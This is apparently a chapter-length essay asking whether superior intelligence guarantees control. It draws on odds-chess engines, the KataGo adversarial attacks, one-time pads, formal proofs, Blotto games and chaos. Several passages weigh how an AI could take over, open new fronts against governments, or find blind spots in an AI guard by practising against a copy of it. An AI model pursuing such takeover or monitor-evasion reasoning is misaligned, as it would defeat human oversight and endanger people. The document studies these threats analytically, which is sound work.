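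An event on 29 November 2025 had already included slow games, prize money and safeguards against cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games in which the engine gave rook odds to players rated from about 1900 to 2463. The humans had an hour and a half each, while the engine moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

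The players were about 1,380 points below Stockfish's estimated rating, so the formula predicts that with equal pieces they would score one point in roughly 2,900 games. With an extra rook they scored 29 per cent, still losing more games than they won. The engine's score corresponds to a rating of 2321. That figure may be too low, because 12 of the 17 players who received a rook were aged between 12 and 23, and young players are often better than their ratings.

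Kaufman concluded that in slow games a fair opponent for the engine would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. There is less evidence at knight odds. The engine won both games it played at those odds in Jerusalem, including one against the highest-rated player there. But in an earlier slow match, described in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew the rest.

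If a top engine with all its pieces is rated about 3,550, Kaufman's estimates imply that giving up a rook lowers its rating by about 1,150 points in slow chess, and giving up a knight by about 950. In blitz against top-50 grandmasters, the rook-odds engine performed at 2,909, a drop of only about 640 points. The 3,550 figure could be well off, because engines and people seldom play each other on equal terms, but an error in it would shift both rook estimates equally and leave the gap of about 500 points between them unchanged.

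### Queen for knight

Nakamura had also played the engine with an extra queen in a match of bullet chess, which is even faster than blitz, and Kaufman says the match was drawn. In March 2026 Kaufman opened a public challenge at a smaller handicap, with the engine starting without its queen and the human without a knight. He offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the engine scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games against the strongest entrants. Kaufman then gave players an extra second per move.

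Even then, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize, by 20 points to 14. Felix Xie, an international master, came closest among the others, with 25 points to 32. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day, and said that playing many earlier games against the queen-odds engine had helped him. On 21 March, Kaufman opened another challenge, in which the engine starts without either knight. He expected that winning would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

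### How the engine comes back

An engine usually trains by playing itself. To train the odds versions, volunteers instead have a network start a piece down in 100,000 to 500,000 games against another network that imitates people. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the volunteers, explains in the thread below Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the two never swap sides. The network so learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other, and can look for moves that people are likely to answer badly.

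The first models to imitate human play included Maia, trained only on people's games from Lichess. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that Maia predicts a person's exact move up to 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 43 per cent for ordinary Leela and 38 per cent for Stockfish. An opponent model that is wrong about almost half of a person's moves was therefore good enough to start with.

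A model of the opponent can change which move is best. Suppose a quiet move gives the engine a 5 per cent chance of winning. A risky move loses if the human finds the one correct reply, and otherwise wins 40 per cent of the time. If the human finds that reply with probability r, the risky move wins with probability 0.4(1 − r), which is better than 5 per cent whenever r is below 87.5 per cent. An engine that expects perfect replies sets r at 1 and rejects the risky move.

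Longer search can make this worse, because the more continuations an ordinary engine examines, the more weight it gives to the replies that defeat its tricks. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) proposed having the engine examine the human's possible replies only briefly, then fixing the probability it assigns to each, so that it still models a fallible opponent however deeply it searches afterwards. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against the same opponent.

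| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins when the search expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

When the engine searched the most, it won either a quarter or four-fifths of its games, depending only on how it modelled its opponent. titotal's Stockfish had plenty of calculating power, but it chose moves as if its opponent would always find the best reply.

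The resulting play looks strange. The engine avoids even exchanges, because trailing 8 to 9 is better than trailing 4 to 5, and it will retreat a well-placed knight to prevent one. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* adds that the engine chooses unusual pawn formations that people have little experience with. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, says that in odds games, keeping up the tension matters much more than finding the best move, and that the engine often gives up a couple of extra pawns to keep the tension.

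Obvious blunders decided few of the Jerusalem games. The players usually gave up some of their lead in complicated positions, made one serious error that brought the game close to level, and then lost through several smaller ones. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score by having an engine judge their moves. Nobody who scored below 97 per cent won, and some players lost with 90 to 92. Kaufman says that at full queen odds the human usually does have to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

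### Why time and exchanges help the human

Suppose a player who is a rook ahead has a 2 per cent chance of a serious error on each move, and one such error loses the game. Over 70 moves, the chance of making at least one is 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or 76 per cent. If more thinking time halves the error rate, the chance falls to about 50 per cent. If the player also exchanges enough pieces to finish in 40 moves, it falls to 33 per cent.

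These calculations fit what players report, although real errors are not independent, since a hard position produces several in a row. In the queen-for-knight games, people needed more than 70 moves on average to win, so even one extra second per move helped a good deal. Kaufman estimates that three times as much time is worth about 200 rating points to a player like Nakamura. The engine gains much less from a slower game because it already plays well in a second or two.

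In Jerusalem, all five human winners simplified into endings they could win. Once an engine has only a few pieces left, its opponent can check every threat.

Some people looked for a draw instead. In the thread where Kaufman reported Nakamura's match at rook odds, an amateur called Pablo Ignacio Restrepo posted three draws against the same engine. In two of them, he locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves, while the engine failed to break through. He finished with five draws and no wins in 14 games, scoring 18 per cent compared with Nakamura's 32 per cent.

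Tuning an engine to exploit people also makes it exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays paper every time will beat an opponent who always plays rock, but will lose to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. Amateurs have also beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into positions that the programs evaluate incorrectly.

### How far to trust the online games

Most of the million games took place on Lichess, where people chose whether to play, how fast, and at what odds. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that this inflates the engine's results in several ways. Once people win regularly, they stop or move on to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing find it interesting and stay. Many play as fast as the engine, although they don't have to. People may also resign early, because the games are unrated and the engine always accepts another game.

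The first effect can be large. Suppose half the players would win 80 per cent of their games and the other half 20 per cent. If the better players play 5 games each and the others 50, people win about 25 per cent of all the games, although the average player would win half. One Lichess user had played more than a thousand of the games in one rating group. The post's author guessed that the ratings calculated from these games were a couple of hundred points too high.

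The Jerusalem results avoid most of these problems, but 31 games is a small sample. If the engine had lost three of the games it won, its score would have been 61 per cent instead of 71. The direction of the evidence is still clear, since engines in 2022 could not reliably beat players rated above 2000 at odds, and Xiong needed to be one of the best blitz players alive.

### Positions that nobody can win

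At some point, missing pieces must defeat any chess player. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel bases an argument about AI on this in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines a machine a hundred times more intelligent than people at everything people do, and gives it only a king and pawns against a full set of pieces. Hoel is not a practised player, but says he would win easily. The machine would lose because there is no clever escape for it to find.

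Hoel extends the argument to StarCraft, a computer game in which players build bases and armies. He thinks a machine that had to start 30 seconds late would probably lose consistently to great human players. In his last game, Conquer the World, a lone agent starts with almost nothing against every nation on Earth, and he says no strategy wins consistently. In his view, intelligence often matters less as games become more complex, because chaos makes prediction harder and greater numbers matter more. He asks how a machine could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather.

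One reader replied that a plan can work whatever happens, and that people can often steer a system whose behaviour they can't predict. For example, a farmer who builds a greenhouse doesn't need to know when it will rain. The reader also pointed out that the claim depends heavily on the word "consistently", since an attack that succeeds one time in five would still be alarming.

Hoel is right about the king and pawns, and the odds engines also have a limit. One reader of the LeelaPieceOdds post who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life beat the engine within nine games when it started without its bishops and knights. That handicap is 12 points by the usual piece values, only 3 more than a queen.

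We cannot use this argument to find the limit in advance. "No-win" can mean that the stronger player loses against perfect replies, or that it loses against the replies its actual opponent will find. A chess engine that starts without its queen is in a no-win position in the first sense, but it still beats most people at blitz. Kaufman writes that two years before the engines reached a million games, it would have sounded crazy that somebody would need nearly an international master's strength to break even with an extra queen. Someone who concluded from titotal's results in 2023 that queen odds were hopeless for any engine would have mistaken Stockfish's limits for those of engines in general.

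Only the second sense matters for people facing a superintelligence, because people will not respond perfectly. Hoel's lone agent may well be in a hopeless position, but that depends on how badly nations would respond as well as on how many soldiers they have.

### What chess leaves out

Chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so the weaker player knows every kind of move the engine can make and sees each one as soon as the engine plays it. The engine won its games at odds without any hidden or unfamiliar kinds of move, which suggests that the results understate what skill could do elsewhere. Secret information, a wider choice of strategies, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side, according to titotal. An AI that started with little could also earn money or recruit people, whereas a chess player can acquire new pieces only by promoting a pawn.

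However, full information also helps the engine, which always knows where the human's pieces are and what each can do. A real-world attacker has to guess at defences it has not seen, and a wrong guess may expose the attacker.

Practice is a clearer reason to think that chess *overstates* the advantage of skill. The engine played hundreds of thousands of training games against imitations of people, its builders adjusted it between matches, and losing did it no harm. In Jerusalem it failed to win 13 of its 31 games at rook odds. That is an excellent result for chess, but an AI that had one chance, needed an outright win and faced the same odds would fail about two times in five. It might rehearse against simulated people, but nobody has a record of failed AI takeovers from which to build the simulation, whereas Maia was built from records of chess games.

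People would also lack practice. Xiong needed a losing day, and many earlier games at queen odds, before he could beat the engine. People could not learn from losing in this way if their first real defeat were final.

The rules of chess also restrict the side with more material. A player with twice as many pieces still moves only one per turn, may not ask for advice and cannot stop the clock to think. In a real conflict, thousands of people could work on the problem at once, using computers, and call in reinforcements from outside the fight. titotal points out that the initial imbalance could be far larger than a queen if every army in the world were fighting an AI that still relied on people for its electricity. That assumes somebody notices the AI in time, whereas both players in a chess game know it has started.

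## When can a weaker side hold out against a stronger one?

The chess players who held out against the odds engines needed extra pieces. In tic-tac-toe, a careful child can draw without a head start against any opponent that follows the rules, even a superintelligence.

Suppose the opponent starts in a corner. The child takes the centre, because every other reply loses to good play. If the opponent then takes the opposite corner, the child plays in the middle of a side, threatening to complete a line, and then only has to block each threat. The child has a safe answer to every other opening too. Tic-tac-toe has only 255,168 possible games, so a computer can confirm this by checking them all.

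In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that checkers, which has about 500 billion billion positions, is also a draw if both sides play perfectly. Nobody could memorise the whole drawing strategy, but a person who copied the moves of Schaeffer's program would never lose. In chess, either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw, so at least one side has a strategy that no opponent can beat. Nobody knows what that strategy is, so a weaker player cannot use it.

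These guarantees cover only legal moves, so they would not stop the tic-tac-toe player in Arbital's example, which pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

### A message that no computer can read

Some forms of secrecy hold even against an enemy with unlimited computing power. A one-time pad is a list of random numbers that two people share in advance and use only once. To send STAY, the sender turns each letter into a number, from A = 0 to Z = 25, and adds the next number on the pad. If the total is above 25, the sender subtracts 26.

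| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Fourth letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | S = 18 | T = 19 | A = 0 | Y = 24 |
| Pad | 5 | 17 | 9 | 20 |
| Total, less 26 if needed | 23 | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| Letter sent | X | K | J | S |

The receiver subtracts the same numbers and gets STAY. An enemy who intercepts XKJS cannot recover the message by trying all 26⁴, or 456,976, possible keys, because every four-letter string results from exactly one key and nothing in XKJS shows which key the sender used. For example, the key 5, 17, 9, 20 gives STAY, and the key 18, 25, 5, 14 gives FLEE.

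Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that this secrecy is perfect. By Bayes' rule,

P(STAY | XKJS) = P(STAY) × P(XKJS | STAY) / P(XKJS)

For any four-letter message, exactly one of the 456,976 possible keys produces XKJS. The last two probabilities are therefore both 1/456,976 and cancel, leaving P(STAY). If the enemy thought STAY was 70 per cent likely before intercepting the message, it should still think so afterwards, having learned only that somebody sent four letters.

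Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message, which makes pads impractical for most purposes. Two strangers on the internet have no shared pad, so they commonly use methods such as RSA, in which one side publishes the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone can quickly factor a small product such as 3,233 into 53 and 61, but real products have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a fast way to factor them on an ordinary computer.

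But nobody has proved that factoring large numbers quickly is impossible, and an enemy with unlimited computing power could try every possible factor. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor them quickly. People's long failure to find a fast method for ordinary computers is some evidence that there isn't one, but AI has recently proved conjectures that experts had failed to prove for decades. A clever discovery could therefore break RSA, but not a properly used one-time pad.

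The pad must be random, secret and used only once. If the sender also encrypts HOLD with the same pad (5, 17, 9, 20), the result is MFUX. Subtracting MFUX from XKJS cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the two messages (11, 5, 15, 21). An enemy who guesses that the second message is HOLD can add this difference to it and read STAY. A wrong guess such as HELP gives the meaningless SJAK. In the 1940s a Soviet supplier issued duplicate pages of pads, which helped American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 telegrams.

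Perfect secrecy also doesn't stop an enemy from changing a message. If the enemy correctly guesses that XKJS means STAY, they can replace it with KCNY, which the receiver will decrypt as FLEE. The sender and receiver can guard against this by adding a check code computed with another secret key, and good codes of this kind also resist unlimited computing power. An enemy who can't read or forge messages may still steal the pad or bribe the receiver.

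### Why checking can be easier than finding

Finding the factors of 3,233, which are 53 and 61, takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms them. Similarly, if a proof has 20 lines and there are ten plausible choices for each, a blind search might have to go through 10²⁰ combinations. A checker only has to confirm that each of the 20 lines follows from the earlier ones by a permitted rule.

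Fermat's Last Theorem shows how large the difference can be. Pierre de Fermat wrote down the claim around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) says the proof filled 129 pages and took people months to verify. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude spent 11 days writing a version in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. This version has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. The checker verifies each step, so no mathematician has to read the whole proof to know that the steps are valid.

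This lets a weaker party use a stronger one's work without trusting it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the AI try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, so an invalid proof has very little chance of getting through. Even a superintelligence would need to find a flaw in the checker or the computer running it to get an invalid proof accepted.

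Checking is this easy only when people can state exactly what they want proved. A computer can check the claim that a program never writes outside its own memory, but the claim that a plan is good for humanity is too imprecise for a computer to check.

### Security proofs for 123 software libraries

An attacker with enough skill may find a flaw that every test has missed. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of random or distorted inputs and watching for crashes. A clean result shows only that none of the inputs tried caused a crash.

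In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had turned many of these tests into proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete the proofs. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years, and a well-known one for the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years.

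EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error. A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory the program may use, and attackers often exploit such errors to take over a computer. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

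The proofs are 180 million lines long according to Smith (2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*) and a billion according to Keles (2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). Either length would be far too long for people to check by hand.

If a proof rules out every flaw of a certain type, even the most capable attacker cannot find one. Barak and Edelman had suggested that people using AI tools might formally verify many more systems and so keep attackers out. The project is a good start, but 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software.

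Even for these libraries, the guarantee does not rule out a program that finishes normally but gives a wrong answer or reveals a password. It also does not cover another program calling the library in a way that the tests did not. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a chip design that is much less common than the x86 design in most laptops and servers. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering the whole run of an x86 program under Linux. Leip says that x86 is notably harder to model.

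A proof also relies on assumptions that the checker does not test. The Ethereum Foundation lists those behind a Lean proof about SP1, a system that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. Lean's checker and the tool that translated SP1 into Lean must both work, and the researchers must have copied the official description of the RISC-V chip correctly. The proof also assumes that SP1's memory is consistent and that certain tables are right.

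Real chips can break such assumptions. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could change the data in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. This can affect even a program that never writes outside its own memory, and a proof about an ideal memory chip does not rule it out, because the ideal chip does not leak electric charge. The evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers also relied on effects that an ordinary circuit diagram leaves out.

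People can also specify the wrong thing. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to specify that the output must contain the same items as the input.

Specialists make mistakes like this often. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of problems that tests whether AI can write verified programs. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which CLEVER's creators had accepted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells help with those decisions,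 but the audit supports their view.

An attacker facing code that has been proved correct would therefore do better looking for a missing line in the specification, an unusual property of the chip, or an employee with a password. The proof still helps because the defender can stop worrying about one large class of attacks and watch for the others.

### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman one

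A much weaker player found a narrow vulnerability in the Go program KataGo, of the kind that a stronger agent would find, according to the moth-trap argument.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

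The attacker started as a neural network that played at random. It played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games, and it trained only on its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's likely next move, but it could not see the numbers inside that network. The researchers started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, they matched it against a stronger version or let KataGo examine more positions before moving.

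The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without lookahead, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost every game in the next 1,000-game test.

So they trained a second attacker against the corrected version, using about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. This attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

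| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games won by the second attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is superhuman when it examines 4,096 positions per move, and examining 10 million can take over an hour on a good home computer. In five games that KataGo lost, the researchers went back to the last point at which it could still have won and let it examine a billion positions, but it chose a losing move in all five.

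The attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. The researchers ran it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the attacker, so no single scale of strength can predict all three results.

People can also learn this attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against the best program available on the server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage so large that a human professional who had it would almost never lose. Pelrine was the weaker player, unlike the players who gave up material and still won in the chess matches at odds.

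### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer set a small share of its practice games to start from positions that contained rings. Later versions hardly ever lost to the original attacker. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers that beat this defence and two others (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

In the second defence, an attacker and a defender took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo uses. The table gives the results when each defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

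| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

All three attackers used a version of the ring. A person would find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs had to learn each one separately. Another attacker found a new weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. It could lead KataGo into giving away two stones in a way that revived a dead enemy group. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, calls this the "gift attack".

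The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a fresh attacker won 81 per cent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against an attack that had stopped changing took little computing. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. The attackers' main advantage was that each final test pitted a new attacker against a defender that could no longer learn.

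This experiment supports one part of the moth-trap argument. A player that had seemed almost unbeatable had a very specific weakness that took few resources to exploit, and years of use by professionals had not exposed it. The experiment also counts against another part of the argument, because finding the weakness did not require a better Go player. People facing a superintelligence might hope to find a similar weakness in it.

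A similar attack on a superintelligence would probably be harder. The attacker could practise against an exact copy of KataGo that never changed or noticed what was happening. A superintelligence might not allow anyone to copy it, and it could learn from the first few attempts. The attacking program was also bad at Go, but the effort behind it was good at searching for ways to beat KataGo. That effort included a team of researchers and thousands of days of computing on specialised chips.

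The same result suggests a risk in using AI systems as guards. A guard that catches almost everything in ordinary tests may still have a blind spot like the ring, and the AI it is guarding may find that blind spot first if it can practise against a copy of the guard.

### Opening new fronts

KataGo's attacker won by steering the game into an unfamiliar kind of position. A weaker side can sometimes also gain by adding places to fight. Game theorists study this with Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices. The side that sends more forces to a battlefield wins it, and each side's score is the share of battlefields it wins. *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu, 2017) traces the game to the mathematician Émile Borel.

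*Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) models a contest in which both sides can add battlefields before dividing their forces. The weaker side adds some if the gap in resources exceeds a threshold, while the stronger side never does. Extra battlefields spread the stronger side's forces more thinly, so the weaker side is more likely to outnumber it on at least one of them.

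In an invented example, an army has three units, a rebel group has one, and the rebels take a town only if they outnumber the army there. If there are three towns, the army can put one unit in each and the rebels win nothing. If there are more, the army can still protect only three. When both sides choose towns at random, which is the best either can do, the rebels take an unprotected town with probability 1 − 3/n, where n is the number of towns.

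| Towns | Chance that the rebels take one | Rebels' average share of all towns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 12 | 75% | 6.3% |

The best number of towns for the rebels depends on what they want. If they care about their share of the territory, they should stop at six, because each town is worth less when there are more of them. If capturing any one town would bring down the government, they should add as many towns as their resources allow. If they need to hold most of the towns, adding more doesn't help, because one unit can never take more than one town. Kovenock and Roberson, in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, likewise emphasise that behaviour depends on how the separate results combine.

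The rebels' gain also depends on the army not seeing where they are going. If the army can watch the roads and move a unit in time, it can protect 12 towns with three units. Scouts or fast transport could help the army more than extra soldiers would. The rebels also may not be able to open a new front whenever they want.

Both sides in these games understand the game equally well and differ only in resources. The weaker side is the one with fewer resources, and it may be the more intelligent one. An AI that controlled a few rented computers would be weaker than governments, and it would have good reason to open new fronts in finance, software or politics. If it later controlled most of the world's factories, people would be the weaker side and would gain from adding fronts, provided they still had some resources to fight with.

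## Why might greater intelligence fail to give control?

An AI that has found an opportunity to act, and an area its opponent defends only thinly, still has to carry out its plan. Some critics accept that a superintelligence would notice things people miss, but doubt that it could use them to gain control. They point out that events are hard to predict, that gaining new knowledge requires experiments, and that other people control the money, access and votes.

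### Pinball

Jeffrey Heninger uses pinball to show that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence. In a calculation for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he simplifies the game to three round bumpers on a flat, frictionless board. Each bumper has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres. The ball moves at a constant speed, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the bumpers for as long as possible.

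Imagine two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved bumper at slightly different points, where its surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles that angle, and the balls then travel at least a distance L to the next bumper. By then the distance between them is at least

(2L/R) × d = 5d

So the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, after 12 bounces it is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than a bumper's radius, so one ball could hit a bumper in the middle while the other missed it. Another bounce or two later, the ball could be almost anywhere on the board.

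Better equipment helps little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for only about four bounces, and placing it a million times more precisely extends this only to about twelve. Quantum mechanics then prevents further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

Weather forecasting has a similar limit. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) note that after about ten days the best simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical average. They also report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, so they think some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would struggle to control a person precisely for long. But nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny differences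 in this way. Averages can also stay predictable when single events are not, so an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones.

Heninger explains that professionals can still play pinball very well because they keep the ball away from the bumpers. They catch it on a flipper, wait, and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers.

As one of Hoel's readers argued, an agent can also control something without predicting it far ahead. Suppose the player could nudge the ball after every bounce, back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the player would correct it again. The player could keep the ball near the intended path for thousands of bounces, even though nobody could have predicted the thirteenth bounce from the first.

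This reply helps an agent that can keep watching and correcting, but much less with the small, one-time push that the moth-trap argument needs. Nobody can aim such a push through a dozen bounces, and an agent that returns repeatedly to adjust its work gives the target more chances to notice. The push has to act through something reliable, as the trap acts through the male moth's response to a scent.

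Chaos alone doesn't imply that a superintelligence would achieve little, since people eradicated smallpox in the same chaotic world. A critic would also have to show that people have already found most of the predictable parts of the world. The AI proofs of 2026 suggest that they had not, at least in mathematics.

### Long plans and Swedish executives

Barak and Edelman argue that greater intelligence gives less of an advantage in long-term strategy. They compare it to weather forecasting, where elaborate models beat simple ones over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until a rule of thumb does just as well. They expect the same in business and politics, where a plan's success depends on many people who are each hard to predict. They conclude that an AI engineer would be far more useful than a human one, but that an AI chief executive would have a much smaller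 advantage, if any.

They also think long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a learner that acts at random gets through ten steps about 35 per cent of the time, but through a hundred steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. The learner would therefore almost never have a success to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can do that with a company or a country.

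As evidence, they cite Dal Bó and colleagues, who matched Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests to the men's later careers.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
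| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |

The average head of a large company scored higher than about 80 per cent of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88 per cent, yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

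The data support this less well than they seem to. Executives' scores rise with the size of their company, even though running a large company presumably takes longer plans and involves more people. Doctors may score highly because medical schools select students by their grades. The table also shows only who gets each job, while the argument depends on whether more intelligent people do the job better. A fairer test would compare the results of similar companies whose executives had different scores.

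The expected three standard deviations would also require companies to choose executives for intelligence alone. Suppose they instead choose the top one in a thousand men on a mixture of traits, such as judgement, energy and contacts. Those men would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on that mixture. If intelligence has a correlation of 0.25 with the mixture, they would average 0.25 × 3.4 = 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on intelligence, the figure in the table. The data are therefore consistent with intelligence being one of several useful traits.

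That is still a problem for anyone who thinks intelligence is nearly all that matters. If the same relation held far outside the human range, an agent that was average in every other way would need to be more than 13 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence to match those executives. But there is no particular reason to expect the relation to hold that far, and data on Swedish conscripts can't show whether it does.

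Readers of the essay raised two other objections. One reader pointed out that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that people cannot match, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. Another doubted that scientists have shorter horizons than politicians. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many politicians look no further than the next election.

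A long project also doesn't have to require predicting far ahead. A company with a ten-year goal can revise its plans every quarter, much as the pinball player catches the ball before aiming again. An AI could do the same. A sudden attack might need little long-range forecasting.

### People with AI helpers

Barak and Edelman argue that an AI's human opponents would have AI systems of their own, built for limited tasks such as finding software flaws or spotting misinformation. They suggest imagining two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The relevant capability gap is between those two firms, and it could be much smaller than the gap between an AI and an unaided person.

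Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of an AI that makes art much faster than a human artist of 2015 could, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with the latest tools. Moths have no similar access to the tools that human chemists use.

Grace expects the remaining gap to depend on the task, because using a separate tool takes slightly longer than using one's own mind. Fetching a calculator adds little to the time a large financial decision takes, but a similar delay could matter in a conflict where seconds count. The helpers also have to be on the side of the people using them. A person who cannot check an adviser's reasoning has to trust it, and the adviser may have the same blind spots as the AI it is supposed to counter, or be a copy of that AI.

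### Waiting for experiments

An agent cannot learn everything by thinking. Clifford Sosin, quoted by Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion (2026), argues that people have only sparse facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the gaps. He says this works extremely well in mathematics and programming, which are orderly and have answers that are easy to check. It works badly for complex systems, where even a very intelligent reasoner has to get new facts through "contact with reality".

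Knowing the underlying laws does not always let scientists predict what a system will do. In quantum mechanics, an exact description of 300 interacting particles, each with only two possible states, can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and check them against measurements. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb knew a great deal of physics, but they did not learn how lithium-7 would behave in the bomb until it exploded.

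Waiting for experiments can limit the advantage of thinking faster. Suppose a project takes 20 rounds of work, each with a week of thinking and a week in the laboratory, so people finish in 40 weeks. A team that thinks ten thousand times faster, like MIRI's imagined nation of scientists, would still need slightly more than 20 weeks because the laboratory work takes just as long.

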